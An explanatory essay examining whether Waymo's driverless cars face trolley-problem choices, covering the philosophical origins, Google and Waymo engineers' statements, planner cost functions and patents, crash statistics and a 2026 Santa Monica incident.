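# Waymo and the trolley problem: does a driverless car choose whom to harm?

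## The trolley problem and how a driverless car decides

A trolley case is a forced choice between two actions, each certain to harm a different person or group. Engineers at Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, have said for more than a decade that their cars make no such choices. Critics answer that software that weighs how likely a collision is against how bad it would be already contains value judgments, because facts about the road alone cannot settle what matters more. They want those judgments to be made openly.

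Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now owns it. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with no human driver (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The service reached its fourteenth city in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). That month, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's figures (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million rides would occur more than once a month, on average, in California.

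### Foot's tram and Thomson's switch

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), an essay about when a person may do harm for the sake of a good end. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track the driver chooses. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer toward the one man.

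Foot compared the trolley case with another in which one death would save five. Rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people find this appalling, and Foot was puzzled about why they accept one death for five on the tracks.

Foot's answer distinguishes negative duties, which are duties to refrain from harming people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge owes the innocent man a negative duty and the hostages only a positive one, and the duty not to harm is generally stricter. Foot assumed that the deaths were certain so that a difference in probability could not explain why we judge the two cases differently. She acknowledged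 that this was artificial, since in real life the man on the track might manage to cling to a foothold on the side of the tunnel.

In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the choice to a bystander. In her version, the trolley's driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die without killing anyone, but throwing the switch kills one person. Thomson read Foot as holding that killing one is worse than letting five die. On that view the bystander must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may.

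Yet everyone Thomson asked rejected saving the five by shoving a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. She argued that the bystander at the switch moves an existing threat from more people to fewer, by means that in themselves violate nobody's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he survives. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

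For philosophers, the trolley problem is the question of why people may sacrifice one person to save five in some ways but not in others. The lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote the 1976 passage in which Thomson named the problem and asked why a driver may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person for organs that would save five patients. Philosophers use such cases to compare the moral weight of killing and letting die. The cases are a poor guide to driving, since Foot thought the driver's choice hardly needed an argument.

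### From trams to cars

Philosophers imagined automated vehicles in stories like these before the public could ride in one. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, points to a 1996 example by Frances Kamm, in which the makers of a self-driving ambulance must program it in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

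Google's cars entered the discussion in March 2012, when they had driven about 200,000 miles with occasional interventions by safety drivers. In *Driving at Perfection*, Bryant Walker Smith (2012), a legal scholar then at Stanford, objected to remarks attributed to people close to the project, including that the car "always does the right thing". He imagined a driver between two big trucks on a narrow mountain road when the brakes of the truck behind fail. The driver can stay in the lane and be crushed, veer right off a cliff, or veer left and hit a motorcyclist. Smith did not say which choice was right, but argued that people would increasingly make such decisions ahead of time, explicitly or by default, and asked who those people should be.

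Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, brought the switch and footbridge cases to a general audience in 2013 with *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article in *The Atlantic*. He argued that we forgive a driver's bad split-second reaction because the driver had no time to think, and that programmers have no such excuse. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) added further cases, including one in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm will hit the more careful rider.

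Another of Lin's cases is closer to Thomson's. A person driving manually is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves into one. If the system had not intervened, it would only have let the five die. A robotaxi is seldom in that position because it has been driving all along, like Foot's tram driver. If it stays in its lane and hits someone, it is not merely letting that person die. The distinction between killing and letting die, which the trolley cases were built to test, therefore mostly disappears with a driverless taxi, leaving the image of a machine choosing a victim.

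Transportation researcher Noah Goodall observed in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that an automated car can predict several ways a crash might unfold and select the path with the least damage or the lowest chance of collision. He concluded that some of these decisions have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to write human morals into software. But he did not think the trolley problem was a good model of this difficulty. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), he called it "fairly straight-forward" because it contains one decision with known consequences.

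According to Nyholm, the wave of newspaper headlines about driverless cars and the trolley problem began around 2015. Much of the later coverage followed the Moral Machine, an online survey run from MIT. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), Smith complained that whom the car should kill had become the question journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often. He called such dilemmas overhyped.

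Carrying the case from rails to roads takes three assumptions:

- The car has exactly two options. A tram on rails does, but a car can brake, steer slightly, or do both at once in any proportion.
- Each option has a certain outcome. On a road a pedestrian may jump clear, and the other driver may brake.
- The car knows who is present. Smith doubted that it could ascertain the number or condition of the passengers in the next vehicle, let alone predict exactly what harm a given maneuver would do to them.

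Lin answered the charge that the trolley problem is unrealistic by comparing it to experiments that send spiders into orbit to learn how gravity affects their webs. Nobody objects to those experiments on the grounds that spiders don't live in space. This is a fair defense of using thought experiments to test principles, but it gives no reason to expect that a car will ever have to choose whom to harm.

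Some of Lin's examples include uncertain outcomes. In one, a car carrying one passenger along a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane, with 28 children and a driver aboard. If a collision would give each of the 30 people a one-in-three chance of dying, it would kill ten people on average, while driving off the cliff would kill one. Driving off the cliff would lead to fewer expected deaths whenever the average risk of death in the collision is above one in 30. Lin doubted that a car should act on this calculation without its passenger's knowledge or consent, but it is much closer to what driving software computes than the trolley problem's choice between certain deaths.

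### How the planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of a driverless car's software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. In outline, the car works through a loop:

1. It senses its surroundings. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog.
2. It classifies what it has detected as cars, cyclists, pedestrians or debris, each with a position and a speed.
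3. It predicts how each of these might move over the next few seconds, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each.
4. It scores a set of candidate paths with a cost function, a formula in which collision risk, traffic law, comfort and delay can all count. The path with the lowest score wins.
5. It drives the first fraction of a second of that path, then starts again with fresh measurements.

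The loop runs many times a second. Unlike the bystander in the trolley problem, who throws the switch once, a car that has begun to move left can change course a moment later if the cyclist ahead wobbles.

The collision part of the score is the expected harm. The planner multiplies the probability of each possible collision on a path by a severity weight, which represents how bad that kind of collision is considered to be, and adds the results.

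Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Path A stays inside the lane and passes the cyclist closely. Path B swings partly over the center line, which gives the cyclist more room but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The severity weights, which are invented for this example, are 1,000 for hitting the cyclist and 300 for hitting an oncoming car.

| Path | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting an oncoming car | Expected harm |
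|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay in the lane | 1 in 10,000 | none | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10 |
| B: cross the center line | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | (0.00001 × 1,000) + (0.0001 × 300) = 0.04 |

With a weight of 300 for hitting an oncoming car, the planner takes path B. If the weight is raised to 1,000, path B scores 0.11 and the planner takes path A. The choice switches at a weight of 900. Only this weight, which sets how bad one kind of crash is compared with another, has changed; the road, the cyclist and the traffic are the same. On almost every such pass, nobody gets hurt whichever path the car takes.

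A real planner would score many more paths than these. In one, the car would slow down and wait behind the cyclist. This might bring the expected harm close to zero but would delay the passenger, so the formula also needs a weight for delay. Google's patents contain calculations of this general form.

### What Waymo trains and what it fixes

In that textbook loop, engineers write the formula by hand, but Waymo now trains most of its system from data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with several parts. One part fuses the camera, lidar and radar signals and picks out objects. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets images with the kind of general knowledge a chatbot has. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is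 clear. Both parts feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo then compresses the large model into a smaller one that can run in the car.

Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. The company's newest description, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), favors fewer and larger models because they let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". It also reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. In the last second before a crash, therefore, the fast part of the system steers. The vision-language model, which comes closest to deliberation, can at most have supplied hints beforehand.

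The fixed rules are mainly in a separate validation layer on board the car. It checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company doesn't trust a single end-to-end model because even the best models still hallucinate. The validation layer is not entirely fixed, though, because it is itself an AI system that draws on reinforcement learning. People set the limits, and a partly trained system determines whether a path would break them.

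Neither of Waymo's posts gives a list of severity weights, and a system trained this way may not contain one. The penalties used in training can have the same effect, for example if the model is penalized more for a near miss with a cyclist than for a hard stop. Waymo also uses a model it calls the Critic to grade the driving on safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. The posts do not explain how heavily the Critic weighs comfort against a little more room around a cyclist.

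## Why Google and Waymo engineers say the car makes no trolley choice

Google and Waymo engineers have publicly answered questions about the trolley problem since 2014, and their answers have differed.

### What they have said since 2014

The earliest answer came in 2014 from Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google X, the research lab where the car project began. He accepted that the car might have to choose, and said that one that could not avoid a crash "would go for the smaller thing". The blog Ethics Alarms quotes the remark without saying where he made it. It also quotes Lin's objection that the smaller object could be a baby stroller or a small child.

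That November, Ron Medford, the project's director of safety, told the Associated Press that people were philosophizing about such cases but "we really haven't studied that issue". Pritchard (2014) reported in *Self-driving cars* that Google was working on the most common driving situations and on driving defensively, hoping to avoid the rare cases in which a crash becomes unavoidable.

Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, discussed the trolley problem in December 2015 at Volpe, a federal transportation research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, he called it "a fun problem for philosophers" and said that human drivers don't reason this way in real time. They react, he said, and may or may not be proud of it afterwards. He said Google's cars did not know who was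 on the sidewalk and could not judge one person's worth against another's ("convict versus nun"). But he also said that the system works hardest to avoid vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then stationary objects.

Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, as saying in August 2016 that the cars had never had to choose "the baby stroller or the grandmother". He said such a case would usually mean that "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier", and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes".

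Around the end of 2020, Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, called the trolley problem "a bit of a distraction" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said it was interesting as philosophy but "not how you go about building a system". He added that parts of the system do evaluate the probability and severity of a collision, which affects how the car behaves.

In August 2024, David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, talked to the *Wall Street Journal* mainly about preventing crashes. In Berk (2024), *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, he says that putting AI in charge removes causes of crashes such as speeding, exhaustion, distraction and intoxication. Near large animals, Waymo prioritizes preventing injury to humans. For chipmunks and birds, its software takes into account that braking or dodging can be dangerous.

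Thrun's rule and Urmson's order conflict. If a car can only hit a pedestrian or a parked van, it would hit the pedestrian under Thrun's rule, because the pedestrian is smaller, and the van under Urmson's order, which protects pedestrians first. Urmson's order still ranks what to hit, though without regard to who anybody is. He denied only that the car compares the worth of individual people, which is a narrower claim than "the car never chooses".

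The engineers give four reasons for dismissing the trolley problem: such cases do not arise, if one did, it would mean there had been an earlier mistake, the car cannot know who people are, and braking is almost always best. Any of these reasons could be wrong even if the others are right.

### Whether such cases arise

Chatham's evidence was that the cars had never encountered a trolley case in what Techdirt described as millions of miles. That is a short distance for an event this rare. Under a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in N miles could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in N, with 95% confidence. For two million miles, this allows up to one trolley case every 670,000 miles, which is far more often than human drivers cause a death.

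Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars who had earlier worked for Google on its car project, argued in *Yikes* (2016) that real trolley dilemmas are very rare. He put the human rate at one death in about two million hours of driving, or some 80 million miles at an average of 40 mph. He had never read of a death or serious injury in which a driver had no escape but could choose whom to hit, and he guessed that such cases were "hundreds of billions of miles, if not more" apart. He argued that a driver who deliberately ran down one person to save another would have made the news. Many invented dilemmas depend on brake failure, which he thought close to impossible in a car that has two braking systems and tests them at every stop.

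Templeton also argued that even a short delay in releasing driverless cars to work on trolley dilemmas would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If one trolley case occurred for every 10,000 road deaths, and driverless cars halved the number of deaths, the cars would save 5,000 lives for each trolley case that better programming might improve.

Anthony and De Freitas reach a similar view in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*. Sam Anthony was a founder of Perceptive Automata, which made software for driverless cars, and Julian De Freitas was a psychologist at Harvard. They find no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no alternative, and argue that programming cars for one would not make them safer. They also worry that publicity about such dilemmas makes people distrust the cars. But they allow that engineers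 may teach a car to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked cars, a priority close to Urmson's order of protection, and that ethical choices enter the programming in that sense.

The lack of news stories is weaker evidence than Templeton suggests. If Urmson is right that human drivers only react, few would know afterwards that they had chosen whom to hit. Crash reports also seldom mention what else the car could have hit.

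The number of trolley cases also depends on how many miles a fleet drives. If they occur once in 200 billion miles, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would have produced about 0.001 of them. If driverless cars drove all of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year, the same rate would give about 15 cases a year. That is a tiny number compared with more than 30,000 annual road deaths, so Templeton is probably right about priorities. But some cases would still occur, and cars running the same software would tend to resolve similar ones in the same way.

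### Whether one would show an earlier mistake

Dolgov compared the dilemma to tuning a detector that can either miss real cases or raise false alarms. An engineer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but it is better to build a detector that makes fewer of both. Similarly, he would rather improve the car's defensive driving than decide between two bad outcomes.

This argument answers many textbook cases. A driverless car knows where the crosswalks are, as Templeton points out, and can approach them slowly enough to stop. The argument works less well when somebody else makes the mistake. Pritchard's article opens with a truck that veers into the driver's lane, leaving a cyclist on one side and a family on foot on the other. The driver may have done nothing a couple of seconds earlier to cause that. Chatham and Dolgov both hedged, saying "usually" and "oftentimes".

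A taxi can drive only so defensively. Ethics Alarms quotes Goodall as saying that a car could guarantee a pedestrian's safety only by slowing to a crawl whenever someone walked nearby on the sidewalk, in case that person jumped into the road. A car that passes people at 25 mph has a small chance of a collision it cannot avoid, and if driving that way counts as a mistake, so does nearly all city driving.

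Even a car that has made a mistake has to do something in the next second. Chatham's argument is a good reason for engineers to spend time on prevention, but it leaves open what the software does when prevention fails.

### Whether the car can tell who people are

Urmson could safely use a convict and a nun as examples because no sensor can detect a criminal record. Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that a car could learn such things only from government databases or from devices that pedestrians carry. A crash is over in seconds, so the car would have to collect this information about everyone nearby, all the time. She considers that a massive breach of privacy. She also objects that ranking people by such facts would make their right to life depend on those facts.

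Simpler facts can also be hard to establish. Templeton wrote in 2016 that low-resolution lidar and radar could barely distinguish two pedestrians from three, that a helmet was almost impossible to make out in a lidar image, and that there was no reason for the cars to distinguish children from adults. Davnall adds that a sensor at street level cannot detect people standing behind others.

Some of this is now out of date. Dolgov described children as a "very special class" of vulnerable road user and said the car should be especially cautious around them. Some riders take a Waymo to school, so the cars drive through school zones. To be more cautious there, the software has to recognize children, or at least the places where they are likely to be. A vision-language model like the one in Waymo's current system can often tell a child from an adult, and might well recognize a nun's habit, but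 it is too slow to steer the car in the last second before a crash.

The claim that "the car cannot know" therefore still holds for a person's history and character, but much less for age. For children, the question is now whether the car should use what it can see. Slowing down near a school makes a crash with anyone less likely without sacrificing anyone. Using age to choose which of two people to hit in an unavoidable collision would be a different matter, and Dolgov did not say that Waymo's cars do this.

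### Whether braking is almost always best

Davnall gives Chatham's advice a basis in physics. She considers a well-maintained car that cannot stop in time and will hit something whether it goes straight or swerves, with no other vehicle involved. Tires grip best while they roll, and braking and turning both use some of their limited grip, so a car that turns must brake less or risk a skid. Braking less means hitting at a higher speed, and a car that skids may spin and hit something side-on. Davnall cites a driver's risk of death at 30 mph as 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.

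Davnall adds that people can react more easily to a car that stays on its course. Children who have run into the road may leap back onto the sidewalk, into the path of a swerving car. To predict confidently that swerving was safer, the car would need information about the height of the curb, the grip of the surface beyond it and whether someone was about to step out from behind a parked van. She concludes that in the case she describes, the car should always brake in a straight line.

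An idealized calculation shows when this advice works. Assume the tires can produce 7 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, the car reacts without delay, and it uses all its grip either to brake or to move sideways. At a speed of v meters per second, it stops in v²/(2 × 7) meters. Moving 2 m sideways, roughly enough to clear a person, takes √(2 × 2/7) = 0.76 seconds at any speed, during which the car travels 0.76v meters forward.

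| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 12.8 m | 10.1 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 28.9 m | 15.2 m |

Suppose someone steps out 11 m ahead of a car doing 30 mph. If the car brakes, it hits the person at about 11 mph. If it swerves, it misses them but enters the next lane at nearly full speed while moving sideways at about 12 mph. Straightening out takes as long as the swerve did and carries the car another 2 m sideways. If there is an oncoming car in that lane, the 11 mph impact is very likely the better outcome. If the person is less than 10 m away, the car hits them even if it swerves.

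At 30 mph, there is a range of distances, less than 3 m wide, at which swerving would avoid a collision but braking would not. At 45 mph the range is almost 14 m wide, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. Davnall's "always" depends on her assumption that the swerve also ends in a collision. When the next lane is empty, swerving can be better than braking.

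Dolgov told Fridman about an incident of this kind in Phoenix, on what he remembered as a 45 mph road. A Waymo car was in the right-hand lane when a woman cycling on the sidewalk tripped and fell directly into its path. The test driver at the wheel avoided her by steering and braking hard. Waymo then simulated what its software would have done, and the simulated car also steered and braked hard. "It's not good enough to just brake," Dolgov said. Waymo ran the simulation itself, but the geometry of the incident makes the result believable.

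The car could miss the woman without hitting anyone else, so this was not a trolley case. If another car had been alongside, the software would have had to compare probably hitting a person lying on the road with possibly sideswiping the other car. Urmson's order of protection favors risking the sideswipe, while Chatham's rule favors braking.

Davnall accepts that other vehicles complicate her answer. Braking does little for a car when a heavy truck is coming straight at it, and mounting a low curb before stopping may be safer. A truck may rear-end a car that brakes hard for a loose tarpaulin. For such cases, she claims only that an emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering as a general policy.

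### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo has far more evidence that its cars prevent crashes than for any claim about dilemmas. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58).

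| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. So the advantage has persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

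The human figures come from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, and they exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of them. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes the human record look better than it is. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results are a poor guide to country roads.

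Fewer crashes mean fewer last-second decisions of any kind, which supports Chatham and Dolgov's point about prevention. The large reductions in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists also count against the fear that Waymo protects its passengers by endangering people outside the car.

The figures cannot show whether a car ever chose between victims, because they count collisions and not the other paths open to the car. If a Waymo swerved to avoid two people and injured a third, the crash would be recorded only as a single injury crash. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, to match the way police count vehicles, so it would exclude a crash in which another driver hit a cyclist while avoiding a swerving Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which hard braking can cause, but the totals include crashes regardless of fault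 and do not show how many began with hard braking.

Even if the cars met no trolley case in 271 million miles, the rule of thumb applied to Chatham's claim means the true rate could still be as high as one every 90 million miles, close to the rate at which human drivers cause deaths. Templeton's guess of one case in hundreds of billions of miles may well be right, but to confirm a rate of one in 200 billion, Waymo would have to drive more than two thousand times as far as it has without meeting one.

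## The case that crash avoidance contains value judgments

The critics' argument does not depend on trolley cases. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, rests it on ordinary driving. In steps, it runs:

1. Every way of driving puts somebody at some risk.
2. A car's speed, its position in the lane and the gaps it leaves affect who bears that risk.
3. Facts about the road can show how large each person's risk is, but not whose risk matters more, or how much delay a smaller risk is worth.
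4. Whoever designs the driving therefore makes value judgments, even if the car never meets a trolley case.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second needs a qualification, because some improvements, such as faster detection of pedestrians, make everyone safer at once. Engineers have to make a value judgment when making one person safer puts someone else at greater risk or slows them down. Goodall's examples include how much room to give a pedestrian, whether that room should depend on how the pedestrian behaves or looks, and how closely to follow the car ahead. Engineers make these choices for a whole fleet, so a slight imbalance in risk eventually leads to an imbalance in crashes.

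Minimizing expected harm involves a value judgment, though an engineer might call it a purely technical goal. It treats a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people as equal to the certain death of one, and many people disagree with that. Goodall notes that the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $9.4 million, yet nobody is allowed to kill someone by paying that sum, and rescuers of trapped miners don't stop when the cost reaches it. He suggests that a life should count for more as death becomes more likely, a view that crash data can't confirm or refute.

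The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) also starts from everyday driving, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Few people would call these dilemmas, but a designer has to decide how fast the car approaches the crosswalk and how big a gap in traffic it accepts, and the fleet then applies those choices constantly.

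The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the use of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that even if these cases never happen, they can isolate one moral consideration at a time, such as whether the number of people harmed matters, which designers can then apply to more complicated choices. Goodall's point about near-certain death limits this method, because a judgment about a certain death may not apply to a one-in-a-million risk.

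### A price list in a Google patent

Teller and Lombrozo (2015) give a numerical example in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent granted to Google. A driverless car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light, and the car could move into the left lane to see the light better.

Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. From its current position, the car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly. In the left lane it would have a 90% chance, so moving gains 100 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 30 points. The car weighs this gain against the total expected harm from moving. The inventors call the weight given to severity "risk magnitude".

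| Bad event | Severity weight | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
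| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car plans to go straight, the total is 8. Subtracting this from the gain leaves a score of 22, which is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car moves. If it plans to turn right at the light, the total is 58 and the score is −28, so the car stays put.

Under these weights, hitting one pedestrian counts the same as five collisions with oncoming vehicles, 20 with the truck, or 2,000 spoiled right turns. Yet the risk of hitting a pedestrian hardly affects the decision. With no turn planned, the weight for hitting one would have to rise 13-fold, to 1.3 million, before the car stayed where it was. A planned right turn is enough by itself to keep the car there, because moving is certain to spoil it.

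Taken literally, 2,000 spoiled turns is a very low value to place on not hitting a pedestrian. Goodall quotes a federal value of $13.30 for an hour of a traveler's time. If a spoiled turn delays one passenger by five minutes, 2,000 of them are worth about $2,200, against $9.4 million for preventing a death. The second figure is more than 4,000 times the first, too large a difference to be explained by the fact that some pedestrians survive being hit.

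The inventors probably never meant the numbers seriously. They say that the details are "for illustrative purposes", and the example concerns getting a better view, not avoiding an imminent crash. Waymo later received a patent with the same title and abstract (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), which shows that the company still wanted to protect the idea, not that its cars use it. But the example shows why the third step of the argument is hard to reject. Once a planner weighs a pedestrian's safety against a missed turn on one scale, somebody has to decide how much each counts, and the resulting numbers look equally technical whether or not they were chosen carefully.

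### Moving away from the truck

Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson, two of the engineers who played down the trolley problem, have a patent on how a car should position itself within its lane. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014) describes a car that calculates how long it will be beside each nearby object and how much room to leave. If it cannot leave the full distance on both sides, it gives some objects priority. With a bus or truck on one side and a small car on the other, it shifts toward the small car.

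Goodall objects that this transfers risk without anyone's consent. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than people in small cars. He presumes the purpose is to favor the less severe crash, but the inventors' stated reason is that trucks tend to wobble. Either way, the small car's occupants get less room because of how somebody else's truck behaves.

The car leaves more room when it passes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians because hitting them has worse consequences. The inventors also suggest treating the gap to a pedestrian as a hard constraint, which the car may never violate, and the gap to a guard rail or a small car as a soft one, which it may. Urmson later described a similar order of protection in public.

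A car that treats types of vehicle differently can also put more risk on people with low incomes, even if nobody intends it. In another of Goodall's examples, a car keeps a longer distance behind vehicles that do unusually heavy damage in a crash. Heavier vehicles generally do more damage, so the car would follow small, cheap cars more closely and hit them more often. If people with low incomes own most of those cars, they bear more of the risk.

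Engineers may patent ideas that never reach the road. Dolgov's remark to Lex Fridman that parts of Waymo's system evaluate the probability and severity of a collision is therefore better evidence about real cars, at least as they were around the end of 2020. Comparing collisions by severity requires a scale, which Dolgov did not describe. It might be the speed of impact or the chance of serious injury estimated from crash records, and either would be mostly physics and medicine. Even then, somebody must decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death. The remark supports the critics on that point, but it gives no reason to think that the cars compare one person's worth with another's.

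### Who bears the risk across a fleet

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, describe the statistical trolley problem: who bears more or less risk across a whole fleet, when no single crash involves a deliberate choice of victim. They cite the bull bar as a precedent. This rigid metal frame protects the front of a vehicle but makes injuries to pedestrians worse. No driver with a bull bar chooses to kill anyone, but the added harm to pedestrians shows up in the statistics, and the European Union restricted the bars.

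Lane position has the same structure. Suppose that the following injuries occur over some large distance (the numbers are invented):

| | Injuries to the car's passengers | Injuries to people in small cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Driverless cars, centered in the lane | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Driverless cars, shifted away from trucks | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Shifting away from trucks prevents three injuries among passengers and causes one more among people in small cars. Nobody could identify the extra victim, because any of the five crashes might have happened anyway. But when engineers choose between the last two rows, they are deciding whether two fewer injuries overall justify one more in a group that gains nothing from the ride.

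In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an extreme example. He imagines that driverless cars replace all others in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that the public would reject it even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

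People would also object to the speeding and the red lights in this example. Another of Koopman's cases better separates those objections from the question of who is harmed. In it, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so three times as many would die. Total road deaths would still fall from about 40,000 to about 22,500, but people too poor to ride would be much worse off.

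Koopman concludes that safety should not be judged by a single weighted total, because one group's safety can then offset harm to another. He would set separate minimum requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. This blocks the worst outcomes, but somebody still has to choose the groups and decide what counts as substantial. Strict priorities also cause problems in the software that plans a car's movements. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid hitting other vehicles whenever it can. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, even though braking would have made the collision slow and much less severe.

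### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). According to the notice, it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The car was empty. It had just dropped a passenger off in front of the school, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

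Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child at once and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The crash report in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) also gives a speed of 6 mph. According to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

This is an impressive result for the last second. It leaves open whether 17 mph was the right speed at which to pass a row of double-parked cars outside a school. Braking equally hard over the same distance always removes the same amount from the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253. The speed at contact for other approach speeds follows:

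| Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | none: the car stops in time |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

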